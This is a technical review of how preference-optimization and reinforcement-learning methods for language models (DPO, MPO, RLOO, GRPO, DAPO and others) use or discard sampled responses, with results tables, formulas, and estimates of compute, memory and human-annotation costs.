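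Gupta and colleagues prove that the set with the lowest cost also permits the highest expected reward. But the proof doesn't justify the rule, because it exempts the best response from suppression. A policy could put all its probability on that response whatever else the developer rejects, so every set permits the same maximum expected reward.

In the experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated 32 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and a Skywork reward model scored them. The baseline was SimPO training on pairs of the best and worst responses to each prompt.

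| Responses kept | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst (SimPO) | 47.6 | 34.6 | 7.51 |
| Best and $k$ lowest | 50.8 | 35.3 | 8.11 |
| Best and lowest of each cluster | 52.4 | 39.4 | 8.12 |
| Best and Opt-Select | 51.6 | 37.9 | 7.96 |

Using several bad responses instead of one added 3.2 points on AlpacaEval 2, but the loss changed too, so the gain may not come from the number of responses alone. The last three rows differ only in the selection rule, so they isolate its effect better. Clustering beat choosing the lowest-scoring responses by 1.6 points on AlpacaEval 2, which could be due to chance, and by 4.1 points on Arena-Hard, which is stronger evidence. It also beat Opt-Select, a more elaborate rule, on every benchmark.

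Gupta and colleagues attribute the advantage to covering responses that a best-versus-worst pair leaves out. A mediocre response, such as a fluent answer with one wrong detail, is neither the best nor the worst of 32, so training on the extremes may never address it. The claim is plausible, and Pukdee and colleagues found that responses of below-average quality helped reward models on safety prompts. But the evidence in *AMPO* consists of overall scores and plots in which the selected responses are more spread out, and neither measures whether the trained model makes fewer subtle mistakes. Taking the lowest response of each cluster also yields higher-scoring bad examples than taking the $k$ lowest overall. A control that picked equally high-scoring responses at random, without clustering, would separate the effect of variety from the effect of avoiding the lowest-scoring responses.

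The experiment also doesn't include a run trained on all 32 responses, so it cannot show how much of their value the small subset recovers. The work on pairs lacks the same comparison.

### Scores from similar judges

Reward models sorted the responses in most of these experiments, and AI judges graded most of the resulting models. If a reward model and a judge both overrate certain answers, such as confident or elaborately formatted ones, then picking the highest-scoring of 200 responses will favor those answers, and the judge will give the trained model higher grades for producing them. Pan and colleagues defend reward-model scores because, where a reward model and an AI judge ranked responses differently, training on the reward model's choices gave better results. This helps in choosing between two automatic scorers but doesn't show how well either matches human judgments.

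Selection also changes a model's abilities less than AlpacaEval 2 scores suggest. In the comparison where better chosen responses raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 8.7 points, accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on grade-school mathematics and by 3.0 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Xiao and colleagues found no consistent change on four academic benchmarks as they increased the number of samples used with their rule from 5 to 200.

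A model's win rate can rise even as the model gets worse. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train small models on fresh samples labelled by a weak reward model. Judged by the same reward model, the trained models often won more than 90% of comparisons with earlier versions of themselves, but their accuracy on standard benchmarks sometimes fell by more than ten points.

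## Reinforcement learning: using or dropping samples in each group

Reinforcement learning doesn't require reducing scores to pairs, as building a DPO dataset does. After a reward model or an automatic checker scores every response to a prompt, a policy-gradient method uses the scores to decide how much to raise or lower each response's probability. Some trainers still drop responses, either because updates are slow or because some groups provide no training signal.

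### A weight for every response

REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, multiplies the gradient of each response's log-probability by its reward. In the running example, this would make A, B, C and D more likely and E less likely, because only E has a negative score. But the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary, so the sign of a score means little. Trainers therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of the policy's usual reward on that prompt, and call the result the response's advantage.

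PPO trains a separate value model to estimate the baseline. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, applied a cheaper estimator from 2019 to RLHF. It is called REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), and its baseline is the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt:

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}}=r_i-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j$$

The other four responses in the example have an average reward of 0.5, so A's advantage is 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5. Lambert explains that leaving a response's own reward out of its baseline makes the baseline independent of that response, which keeps the gradient estimate unbiased.

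*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}}=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The five rewards have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.87.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| RLOO advantage | +1.50 | +0.50 | +0.25 | −0.50 | −1.75 |
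| GRPO advantage | +1.38 | +0.46 | +0.23 | −0.46 | −1.61 |

Every response now has a weight, including the three that a best-versus-worst pair leaves out. The two rows of advantages are proportional, so within one prompt both methods update the model in the same direction. They differ across prompts because if the five rewards were ten times closer together, RLOO's advantages would shrink tenfold and GRPO's would stay the same.

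*DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses to each math question and scored them with a trained reward model. It argues that group-relative advantages suit reward models because these models are trained on comparisons between responses to the same question.

### All the responses against the best one

Ahmadian and colleagues compared RLOO with RAFT, a form of rejection sampling that keeps only the best response in each group. Both methods used the same reward models, trained on human preferences about summaries and chatbot dialogue. GPT-4 judged the trained models' answers to 1,000 test prompts against answers from the datasets. The table shows win rates in percent.

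| Method | Responses per prompt | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RAFT | 4 | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| RLOO | 2 | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RAFT | 2 | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 |

RLOO beat RAFT in all six comparisons, and in two out of three cases RLOO with two responses also beat RAFT with four. Ahmadian and colleagues credit RLOO's use of every sample. However, its average lead fell from 5.3 points with two responses to 2.4 with four, even though RAFT discards a larger share of the group at four, so the amount of discarded text is probably not the main reason for the lead. RLOO also makes bad responses less likely, which RAFT cannot do because it only imitates good ones. A policy-gradient run on only the best and worst of the four responses would have distinguished between the two explanations.

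### Groups that carry no signal

A group with identical rewards has advantages of zero throughout, which happens often when a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For such rewards, and leaving aside the limits that GRPO places on large updates, its gradient for one prompt simplifies to

$$\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}\;\big(\bar g_+-\bar g_-\big)$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of correct responses, and $\bar g_+$ and $\bar g_-$ are the average gradients of the correct and the wrong ones. The square root is the group's standard deviation, and *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* treats it as the size of the learning signal. With eight responses it is 0.5 if four are correct, 0.33 if one is correct, and zero if all or none are. In the group with one success, that response gets an advantage of 2.65 and each of the seven failures gets −0.38.

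If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of N is unanimous with probability $p^N+(1-p)^N$.

| Chance of solving the problem | N = 2 | N = 8 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.8% | under 0.01% |
| 10% or 90% | 82% | 43% | 19% |
| 2% or 98% | 96% | 85% | 72% |

The share of unanimous groups tends to grow during training as the policy learns to solve more of its problems reliably. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses dynamic sampling, which discards unanimous groups and refills the batch. The Olmo 3 developers do the same. Each DAPO batch holds 512 prompts with 16 responses each, or 8,192 responses. If half the groups are unanimous, filling the batch requires sampling about 16,400 responses.

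Dynamic sampling was the last of five changes that the developers made to GRPO while training Qwen2.5-32B. It raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50, but the size of that gain is uncertain because the paper gives only one score per version of the recipe. The paper also reports that total training time hardly changed, because the policy needed fewer updates to reach the same score and because processors working in step could generate extra short responses while waiting for the longest ones. The second reason applies only where hardware would otherwise sit idle, and the extra responses still use computation.

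*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports less success with dynamic sampling. With groups of eight, it improved the training objective but not accuracy on the task, and each step took substantially more computation. The paper suggests that the filter may remove a prompt's correct responses and leave only inferior ones. DAPO's rule removes only whole groups, so it cannot do this to a group that contains both correct and incorrect responses. The experiment may therefore have tested a different filter.

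A more basic objection, raised in *Reinforce-Ada* (2025), is that with a fixed group size the filter mostly discards the hardest and easiest prompts and so biases training towards problems of medium difficulty. The paper proposes varying the number of samples by prompt. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) argues similarly that two to four responses to a moderate problem already include a right and a wrong answer, while a hard problem may yield its first correct answer on the tenth attempt. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps DAPO's filter but amplifies the advantage of rare correct answers to hard prompts.

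### Dropping responses to speed up training

The high-variance rule from *Not All Rollouts are Useful* discards responses even from groups that carry a signal. The paper proves that the K responses the rule keeps are always some of the highest-scoring and some of the lowest-scoring, so a program only has to sort the rewards and try each split of K between the two ends. In the running example with K = 3, the rule keeps A, B and E. Recomputing the advantages within that subset gives +1.04, +0.31 and −1.35. Computing them from the full group before selecting worked less well.

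The experiments, on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and chemistry, measured how much sooner the method reached 99% of ordinary GRPO's peak accuracy.

| Model and task | Generated, then kept | Generated and kept by ordinary GRPO | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, GSM8K | 64, 16 | 16 | 2.0× |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GSM8K | 64, 16 | 8 | 3.0× |
| Qwen2.5 3B, MATH | 32, 8 | 16 | 2.0× |
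| Qwen2.5 3B, chemistry | 64, 16 | 16 | 1.8× |
| Qwen2.5 3B, GSM8K, eight GPUs | 512, 128 | 512 | 1.7× |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K, eight GPUs | 512, 128 | 512 | 1.7× |

Only the last two rows compare dropping responses with training on all of them. In those rows, discarding three-quarters of the group cut the time by about 40%. In the first four rows, the baseline generated far fewer responses, so the speed-up shows the value of choosing from a larger pool.

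In the first setting, training on the high-variance subset worked better than training on a random subset, an evenly spaced one, or only the highest-scoring responses. Results were best with about 64 generated responses and got worse beyond 128 because generation became slow. The number of responses kept made little difference until it fell to four or fewer.

### Groups of two

With K = 2, the responses that rule keeps would get advantages of +1 and −1, much like a DPO pair. *It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) generates only two responses per prompt to begin with. With right-or-wrong rewards, the two get +1 and −1 if only one answer is correct, and both get zero otherwise.

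Two samples per prompt can be enough to estimate a baseline because the errors average out over many pairs. A correct response gets an advantage of +1 only when its partner is wrong, which happens with probability $1-p$, so its average advantage is $1-p$. The average for a wrong response is $-p$. These averages equal the reward minus the policy's true success rate, which is also what RLOO gives on average with any group size. Pairs make the estimate for each prompt noisier, but they let a batch of fixed size cover more prompts.

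Wu and colleagues trained three models for ten passes over 7,500 problems from either MATH or DAPO's training set. Each update used 512 responses, either two for each of 256 prompts or 16 for each of 32 prompts. Over the ten passes, this came to 150,000 responses with two per prompt and 1.2 million with 16. The accuracy figures below are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model and training problems | Before training | Groups of 2 | Groups of 16 | Hours (2) | Hours (16) |
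|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, MATH | 18.1 | 33.4 | 34.3 | 2.1 | 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, MATH | 21.3 | 40.4 | 39.9 | 2.4 | 9.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B, MATH | 33.3 | 42.2 | 43.8 | 7.1 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, DAPO | 18.1 | 33.9 | 35.9 | 2.1 | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, DAPO | 21.3 | 41.7 | 42.9 | 3.6 | 17.7 |

Wu and colleagues report that pairs kept 98.1% of the larger groups' performance in 21% of the training time. The 98.1% includes what the models could already do before training. Pairs kept about 94% of the improvement shown in the table, which is still a good result for an eighth of the responses. They scored one point lower on average, close to how far single pairs fell behind group-wise losses in the *GroupDPO* test on fresh mathematics samples.

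However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of group size. The runs with pairs used a learning rate eight times as high and made an eighth as many updates. No run with groups of 16 stopped after 150,000 responses, so part of the saving may come from skipping the end of the long runs, where extra training adds little whatever the group size.

Pairs may work poorly on hard problems, since at a 10% success rate both responses are right or both are wrong 82% of the time. Wu and colleagues argue that eight pairs spread over training are at least as likely to contain a correct answer as one group of 16, provided the policy doesn't get worse. That is true when the total number of attempts is equal, but their pairs had only an eighth as many attempts. On AIME 2025, the distilled DeepSeek model solved 46.8% of problems at least once in 32 tries after training with pairs, and 56.4% after training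 with groups of 16. The 7B model trained on MATH did better with pairs, 38.9% against 34.2%, so the evidence is mixed. In a longer run on MATH, pairs with DAPO-style resampling overtook groups of 16 in less time.

According to the paper's subtitle, GRPO "is secretly DPO". The formula for right-or-wrong rewards shows that both methods make good responses more likely relative to bad ones. DPO gives a pair less weight as the policy learns to separate the two responses, whereas GRPO's weighting depends only on the rewards.

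### Follow the Winners

A more general account of that link comes from de Vries, Lawrence and Dai (2026), in *Follow the Winners*. They start from a group of responses and a comparison among them, and ask which policy would make that outcome likely. If the comparison is a Plackett-Luce ranking of two responses, the answer is DPO. If it is the choice of a single winner, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the rewards, response $i$ gets the weight

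$$r_i-\ln\sum_j e^{r_j}$$

For A this is −0.74, the logarithm of its 48% chance of being picked first. Replacing the second term with the average reward turns the weight into $r_i-\text{mean}(r)$, which is GRPO's advantage before the division by the standard deviation. This connection is looser than the exact one to DPO because the replacement gives an upper bound, and a policy can raise an upper bound without raising the quantity it bounds.

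De Vries and colleagues use the same framework to derive a method that needs no groups. It is meant for agents that act on live systems, where nobody can restore the starting state to collect a second attempt. The trainer stores past attempts in a buffer, repeatedly draws a few at random, keeps the top K, and has the policy imitate them. Middling attempts still count, but less than better ones. If a buffer held five attempts, ranked A to E, and the trainer kept the better of every random two, A would supply 40% of the training examples, B 30%, C 20%, D 10% and E none. Because the buffer mixes tasks, the trainer may also keep an attempt merely because its task was easier.

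On the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, keeping the best one or two of five attempts performed about as well as PPO and as GRPO with groups of eight. With three kept, the success rate peaked at around 40% and then collapsed. Rewards in Sokoban are mostly success or failure, so when fewer than three attempts succeeded, the policy imitated failures. On Search-R1, a question-answering task with a search tool, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached 35.5% accuracy by keeping one attempt in four. The scores for GRPO (33.6%) and PPO (32.5%) come from the earlier Search-R1 paper, so de Vries and colleagues reasonably claim only to match them.

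The analysis of noisy rewards matters more for human preferences. If random noise is as large as the spread of rewards in the buffer, a response whose true average is one point above the rest counts as only 0.71 above in DPO. Noise sometimes reverses the order of a pair, which pulls every response towards the middle. GRPO's average target does not shift, since positive and negative errors cancel. But in simple simulated choices, GRPO needed a lower learning rate to stay stable as noise grew, and it failed when rewards were occasionally enormous, while methods that use only the order of the rewards handled those rewards.

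### From checkable answers to human preferences

Most of this evidence comes from tasks where a program can verify the result. A reward model trained on human preferences gives almost every response a slightly different score, so few groups have identical scores and DAPO's filter has almost nothing to remove. Those groups are replaced by ones with nearly equal scores, and GRPO magnifies the differences when it divides by the standard deviation. Five answers whose scores differ by hundredths of a point can get the same advantages as A to E, even if those differences are only errors in the reward model. RLOO would give such a group very little weight.

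This weakness is worse with pairs. With continuous scores, two-response GRPO gives B and C, which labellers can barely tell apart, the same advantages of +1 and −1 as A and E. RLOO would give ±0.2 to B and C and ±2.6 to A and E. Wu and colleagues leave continuous rewards to future work.

Dropping the middle of a group is also riskier with a reward model than with a checker. The response a checker scores lowest is wrong, but an extreme score from a reward model may be an error. The DPO experiments with several hundred samples showed that the lowest-scoring response can be a poor one to learn from. *DAPO* avoided a reward model because policies learn to exploit its errors, and *Not All Rollouts are Useful* warns that results may differ for open-ended dialogue.

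The RLOO experiments are the most direct evidence on human preferences. When Ahmadian and colleagues added random noise to the reward model's scores, RAFT's training reward fell much further than RLOO's at the two higher noise levels, as expected, since RAFT relies entirely on identifying the best response. Random noise is a mild test, however, because a real reward model also makes consistent mistakes, and using all the responses doesn't average those away. The study did not examine whether the policies exploited such mistakes, and it used no human judges.

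It does suggest that small groups can work with a learned reward model. Going from two responses to four raised RLOO's average win rate only from 61.3% to 61.9%. The win rate rose 3.7 points on summaries and fell 3.9 points on dialogue with Pythia.

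## Measurements of compute and memory

Training on 16 responses to a prompt means processing eight times as much response text as training on one pair. Total compute usually rises less than eightfold, because the pipeline has often already generated and scored all 16 responses. It can rise much more than eightfold if the software processes the same response again for every comparison.

### Counting the passes

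Training on a response takes two passes through the model. The forward pass runs the text through the model's layers to calculate the response's probability. The backward pass goes back through the layers to calculate how each parameter should change, and takes roughly twice as much computation as the forward pass.

If a developer splits a ranking of K responses into separate pairs, as OpenAI first did for InstructGPT, the model processes each response K−1 times. Processing the whole ranking together requires only one pass per response, because each response's score can be reused in all its comparisons.

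| Responses ranked (K) | Pairs | Responses processed, as separate pairs | Responses processed, jointly | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| 9 | 36 | 72 | 9 | 8 |
| 16 | 120 | 240 | 16 | 15 |

The repetition is smaller when a loss compares only good responses with bad ones. Eight good and eight bad responses make 64 pairs, so the model has to process 128 responses instead of 16 if each pair is processed separately.

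### Why groups run out of memory

The backward pass needs the intermediate values, or activations, that the forward pass computed at each layer, so the software keeps them in GPU memory until the backward pass has used them. With an ordinary imitation loss, this needn't take much space, because the loss on response A doesn't depend on response B. The software can run both passes on A, free the memory and move on to B.

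A group-wise loss can't be split up so simply. In all-pairs DPO, with A and B as the good responses and D and E as the bad ones, A's gradient depends on how far A's score is above D's and E's. The software has to compute those scores before it can start A's backward pass. A plain implementation runs the forward pass on the whole group first and stores every response's activations for the backward pass, so its memory use grows with the number of responses.

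In *PrefixFlow*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on eight GPUs with 96 GiB of memory each, one sequence at a time, and found that the ordinary trainer could fit at most 17,920 tokens. Sixteen responses of 2,000 tokens each total 32,000 tokens, not counting the prompt.

### Separating the responses again

*GroupDPO* solves the problem by finding out how hard to push each response before doing any of the memory-hungry work. Each update takes four steps:

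1. The policy runs a forward pass on every response without keeping activations. Combined with the reference model's log-probabilities, this gives the implicit scores.
2. The software calculates the derivative of the group's loss with respect to each score. This is the response's coefficient, $c_i$. The calculation may involve many pairs, but it works on a handful of numbers and takes almost no time.
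3. The software treats the coefficients as constants. It takes one response at a time, runs a normal forward pass, and then runs a backward pass on $c_i s_i$ alone. It can free that response's activations before starting the next.
4. The software adds up the gradients and updates the parameters.

In the earlier example, where A and D had scores of +1 and B and E had scores of −1, the all-pairs loss gave B a coefficient of −0.35. Training on B then means minimizing $-0.35\,s_B$, which doesn't involve the other responses.

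The gradient stays the same because of the chain rule. The parameters $\theta$ affect the loss only through the scores, so

$$\nabla_\theta L=\sum_i\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i}\,\nabla_\theta s_i=\sum_i c_i\,\nabla_\theta s_i=\nabla_\theta\sum_i c_i\,s_i(\theta)$$

The left side is the gradient of the group-wise loss, and the right side is the gradient of the separated loss. They are equal only at the parameters used to compute the coefficients, so the software has to recalculate the coefficients at every update. The value of the separated loss is not meaningful by itself. Standard optimizers such as AdamW use only the gradient, but an optimizer that also used second derivatives could behave differently on the two losses.

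The two versions don't match perfectly because computers round numbers. *GroupDPO* compared them on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, using random text and groups of two to eight. The cosine similarity between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, was above 0.98 in most settings and never below 0.959. The lowest value came from a test that differed from others only in its optimizer and learning rate, neither of which can affect the first gradient, so it is probably noise. The differences didn't grow steadily with group size.

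### What the method costs

If a forward pass takes one unit of work and a backward pass takes two, ordinary training takes three units per response. The extra forward pass raises this to four, an increase of a third. Many trainers save memory through gradient checkpointing, which stores only some activations and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. If that recomputation takes as much work as a full forward pass, training already takes four units, so the extra pass adds only a quarter.

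The table applies the first estimate to a prompt with eight good and eight bad responses.

| Implementation | Responses with activations in memory at once | Work per prompt, in forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on one pair | 2 | 6 |
| All-pairs, plain | 16 | 48 |
| All-pairs, one pair at a time | 2 | 384 |
| All-pairs, fixed coefficients | 1 | 64 |

*GroupDPO* timed the three all-pairs versions on one 80 GB H100 GPU, using the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model and Gemma 3 4B with gradient checkpointing. It subtracted the memory used by the parameters and optimizer state to isolate the memory that grows with group size.

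The measurements followed the same pattern as the estimates. The plain version used rapidly increasing amounts of memory as group size grew, and it often ran out with larger groups or longer text. Training on one pair at a time kept memory use fairly stable, but the time per step grew with the square of the group size. With fixed coefficients, memory use was low and almost the same for every group size, and steps took somewhat longer than with the plain version but far less time than with separate pairs. The plain version didn't fit in memory in the paper's main experiments, which allowed responses of up to 8,192 tokens.

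The method removes the memory barrier, but the table's estimate is that training on all 16 responses still takes almost 11 times as much computation as training on one pair.

### MPO and DPO at equal training time

A group-wise loss that takes longer per step could still produce a better model in the same training time. Gupta and colleagues tested this by training Mistral 7B with MPO and with DPO and comparing the models after equal training time. MPO had the higher AlpacaEval 2 win rate at every checkpoint, with and without length correction.

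MPO trained on four responses per prompt and DPO on two. If the time per step depends on the amount of text, DPO had covered about twice as many prompts as MPO at each checkpoint. This test would then be very similar to the one in which MPO with 25% of the data beat DPO with 50% on the same model and benchmark, so the two results are closer to one piece of evidence than two. Neither result includes the time needed to generate and score the responses, which would matter to a developer starting with only prompts.

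### Computing the prompt once

In this kind of language model, the internal values at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the values for a prompt are the same whatever response follows. An ordinary trainer still recomputes them for every response.

Wang and Hegde (2024), in *Accelerating Direct Preference Optimization with Prefix Sharing*, put the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response into one sequence. They blocked the rejected response's access to the chosen one, so that both probabilities came out as they would have separately. If the prompt has $p$ tokens, each response has $c$, and time is proportional to the number of tokens, the speed-up for a pair is

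$$\frac{2(p+c)}{p+2c}$$

The table compares this ideal with the speed-ups measured on eight H100 GPUs. The ideal is calculated from the median ratio of prompt length to response length in each dataset. Packing means filling each training sequence with several short examples.

| Dataset | Prompt length ÷ response length | Ideal speed-up | Measured | Measured, both versions packed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
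| UltraFeedback | 0.42 | 1.17× | 1.11× | 1.17× |
| HH-RLHF (dialogue) | 2.15 | 1.52× | 1.07× | 1.41× |
| Tulu-HelpSteer (chat) | 6.34 | 1.76× | 1.47× | 1.48× |
| TLDR (summaries) | 11.14 | 1.85× | 1.12× | 1.35× |

The gains fell well short of the ideal on datasets with short examples, where fixed overheads take up a larger share of the time. Packing recovered much of the difference on dialogue but less on summaries.

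Sharing the prompt saves more tokens in larger groups. With N responses, the number of tokens falls from N(p + c) to p + Nc because the prompt is processed once instead of N times. On UltraFeedback, training on 16 responses would then take 6.8 times as many tokens as training on a pair that also shares its prompt. On TLDR, where the post is much longer than its summary, the ratio would be only 2.1. Extra responses therefore add relatively few tokens when the prompt is long and the responses are short.

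*Prefix Grouper* (Liu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to whole groups in GRPO and proved that the gradient doesn't change. For a group of G responses, the computation approaches 1/G of the ordinary amount as the prompt becomes much longer than the responses. But the method puts the entire group into one sequence, so all the responses must again be held in memory together.

Li and colleagues avoid this by processing the prompt separately. Their trainer runs the prompt forward once and saves the values that later tokens need. It then trains on the responses in small batches, summing the gradients for those saved values. Finally, it uses the summed gradients to run one backward pass through the prompt. This should work with fixed coefficients, since both methods let responses train separately, but the experiments used GRPO rather than a group-wise DPO loss.

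In a test with long retrieved documents in the prompt and 16 responses per prompt, the method made updates 6.1 times as fast. The whole training step was only 1.9 times as fast because updates had taken about half of its time. When responses were five times as long as the prompt, training was only 1.17 times as fast, even with 128 responses per prompt. Prompts made up just 2% to 8% of the text in the mathematics and coding data that Li and colleagues examined, so sharing them would save almost nothing.

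### How much of the time goes on generation

In reinforcement learning, generating responses often takes longer than training on them, because the software has to read the model's weights from memory again for every token. According to *SortedRL* (2026), memory bandwidth usually limits generation speed. A training update can process all of a response's tokens in parallel, because they already exist.

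The share of training time spent generating responses varies widely between measurements. It averaged 65% across four algorithms in *SRT* (2026). In *TAILROLL* (2026), which allowed up to 16,000 tokens per response, generation took 1,946 of 3,135 seconds, or 62%. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* cites earlier figures of about 70%, 85% and, for very long responses, over 90%. Its own tests gave 49% on ordinary production-style requests and 58% on a version with longer reasoning.

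Most of these figures come from reasoning tasks. Chat responses are usually shorter, so generation probably takes a smaller share of the time in ordinary RLHF. A learned reward model also takes longer to score responses than a simple answer checker.

The longest response can delay the whole step. In *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026), one 16,000-token response took 157 seconds at the usual speed and 446 seconds in slow periods. Steps with fresh responses took 353 seconds on average, compared with 110 seconds for a related method that trained on stored ones. Saving responses can therefore be worthwhile even if a developer has no immediate use for them, although older responses may no longer resemble what the policy would write.

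### A budget for 16 responses

Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, timed GRPO on Qwen3-14B with 64 H200 GPUs. Generating 8,192 responses of up to 4,096 tokens took 106 seconds, and updating the policy on all of them took 104 seconds. The rest of the 248-second step went to other work, which the budget below leaves out.

The same number of responses would cover 512 prompts with N = 16. Suppose a developer scores them with a reward model of the same size and then trains the policy once, using either DPO on the best and worst responses to each prompt or a group-wise loss on all 16. The reward model and the reference model each need one forward pass per response. If a forward pass takes a third of the update time, a pass over all 8,192 responses takes about 35 seconds. The group-wise loss needs one more pass over them to compute its coefficients. The first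 column shows the compute used when the developer samples only two responses per prompt.

| Seconds on 64 GPUs | Sample 2, train on both | Sample 16, train on best and worst | Sample 16, train on all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate | 13 | 106 | 106 |
| Score with the reward model | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Run the reference model | 4 | 4 | 35 |
| Find the coefficients | 0 | 0 | 35 |
| Train the policy | 13 | 13 | 104 |
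| Total, rounded after adding | 35 | 158 | 315 |

Discarding 14 of the 16 responses after scoring removes seven-eighths of the training text but only half of the total compute time. Most of the remaining time goes to generating and scoring responses that the developer then discards. Sampling two responses instead of 16 would cut the remaining time by 78%, though the resulting pairs would be less clear-cut. A developer could also sample four responses and train on all of them in about 79 seconds, half the time needed to pick two from 16 and train on those. The training experiments don't compare these last two options at equal total compute time.

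These are rough estimates, and the first column is probably a little low because generation is less efficient in small batches. When Kim and colleagues tripled the number of responses, generation took only 2.6 times as long.

Discarding responses saves more time when a developer trains several times on the same data, for example to try four learning rates. Generation, scoring and the reference model's pass are needed only once, so the four runs take a total of 197 seconds with the best-versus-worst pair and 732 with all 16 responses. If the responses and scores come from a public dataset, even a single run takes about ten times as long with all 16.

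Discarding saves least when fresh responses are long. In reinforcement learning, if updates take a share $u$ of each step, training on two of N responses shortens the step by at most

$$u\left(1-\frac{2}{N}\right)$$

Updates took 42% of the GRPO step in the Qwen3-14B measurements, so with N = 16 the saving would be 37%. If generation took 90% of the time, the saving could not exceed 9%.

The dollar costs are modest. *Olmo 3* prices an H100 GPU at $2 an hour. At that rate, a dataset of 60,000 prompts would cost about $150 with two responses sampled per prompt, $660 with the best and worst of 16, and $1,300 with all 16, though H200s probably cost somewhat more. If people, rather than a reward model, judged the responses, even one label per prompt at $1 each would cost $60,000.

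## Annotation studies: what ranking more responses costs

When people judge the responses, their time usually costs far more than the GPU time. A developer with a fixed labelling budget has to choose between having them rank more responses to the same prompts and having them compare pairs of responses to other prompts.

### Counting comparisons

Suppose a labeller compares two responses at a time and never contradicts an earlier answer. Finding the best of K responses takes K−1 comparisons, as in a knockout tournament. To find the worst as well, the labeller can compare the responses in pairs, then look for the best among the winners and the worst among the losers. This takes 3K/2 − 2 comparisons, rounded up. A full ranking takes at least $\log_2(K!)$ comparisons, rounded up, because K responses have K! possible orders and no comparison is guaranteed to rule out more than half of those remaining.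 Merge insertion, a sorting method, reaches this minimum for 4, 5 and 9 responses and needs one extra comparison for 16.

| Responses (K) | Best | Best and worst | Full ranking | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| 9 | 8 | 12 | 19 | 36 |
| 16 | 15 | 22 | 46 | 120 |

Fully ranking five responses takes only one more comparison than finding the best and worst, but fully ranking 16 takes more than twice as many comparisons as finding the best and worst. Sorting takes fewer comparisons than comparing every pair because some results can be inferred. If A beats B and B beats C, annotators don't need to compare A and C. But a mistake can then spread to pairs that nobody compared. Comparing every pair can expose contradictions between judgments.

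A labeller who sees several responses on one screen may need fewer steps. In the format that Kiritchenko and Mohammad tested, the labeller makes two picks from four items instead of the four comparisons in the table. The format was more reliable than rating scales, especially with about five or fewer annotations per item.

### Reading once, judging several times

Suppose a labeller takes 60 seconds to read a prompt, 60 to read each response, and 20 to make each decision. Comparing one pair then takes 200 seconds. If seven different people make the seven comparisons needed to rank five responses, they take 1,400 seconds in total, mostly to read the same text. One person who reads everything once and remembers it can make all seven comparisons in 500 seconds.

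*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) measured how much time extra judgments add after careful reading. Annotators compared two long answers to a deliberately difficult question about a document. Choosing the better answer took 419 seconds on average. Choosing it and also marking the passages they liked or disliked, with reasons, took 455 seconds, only 9% more.

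A language model rewrote the passages marked as disliked one at a time, and each version formed a preference pair with the one before. This gave about ten pairs per comparison instead of one, without labellers ranking more responses. In human evaluation, the model trained on these pairs had an Elo score of 1634, against 1465 for a model trained on the ordinary comparisons, a gap that corresponds to winning about 73% of the time. The number of pairs explains little of this gap, because a version trained on far fewer of the rewrites still scored 1620. The labellers' extra 36 seconds helped mainly by making the pairs clearer.

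### How long a ranking takes

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues timed people ranking items, though the items were single words. Participants either picked the most positive word in a set and labelled it positive or negative, or ranked the whole set and marked where the positive words ended. For a set of $m$ words, the fitted times in seconds were

$$t_{\text{pick}}=4.01+0.63\,m,\qquad t_{\text{rank}}=-0.32+4.41\,m$$

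Picking from four words took about 6.5 seconds, and ranking them took about 17.3 seconds. Ranking time grew roughly in proportion to the number of words, although the number of pairs grows quadratically.

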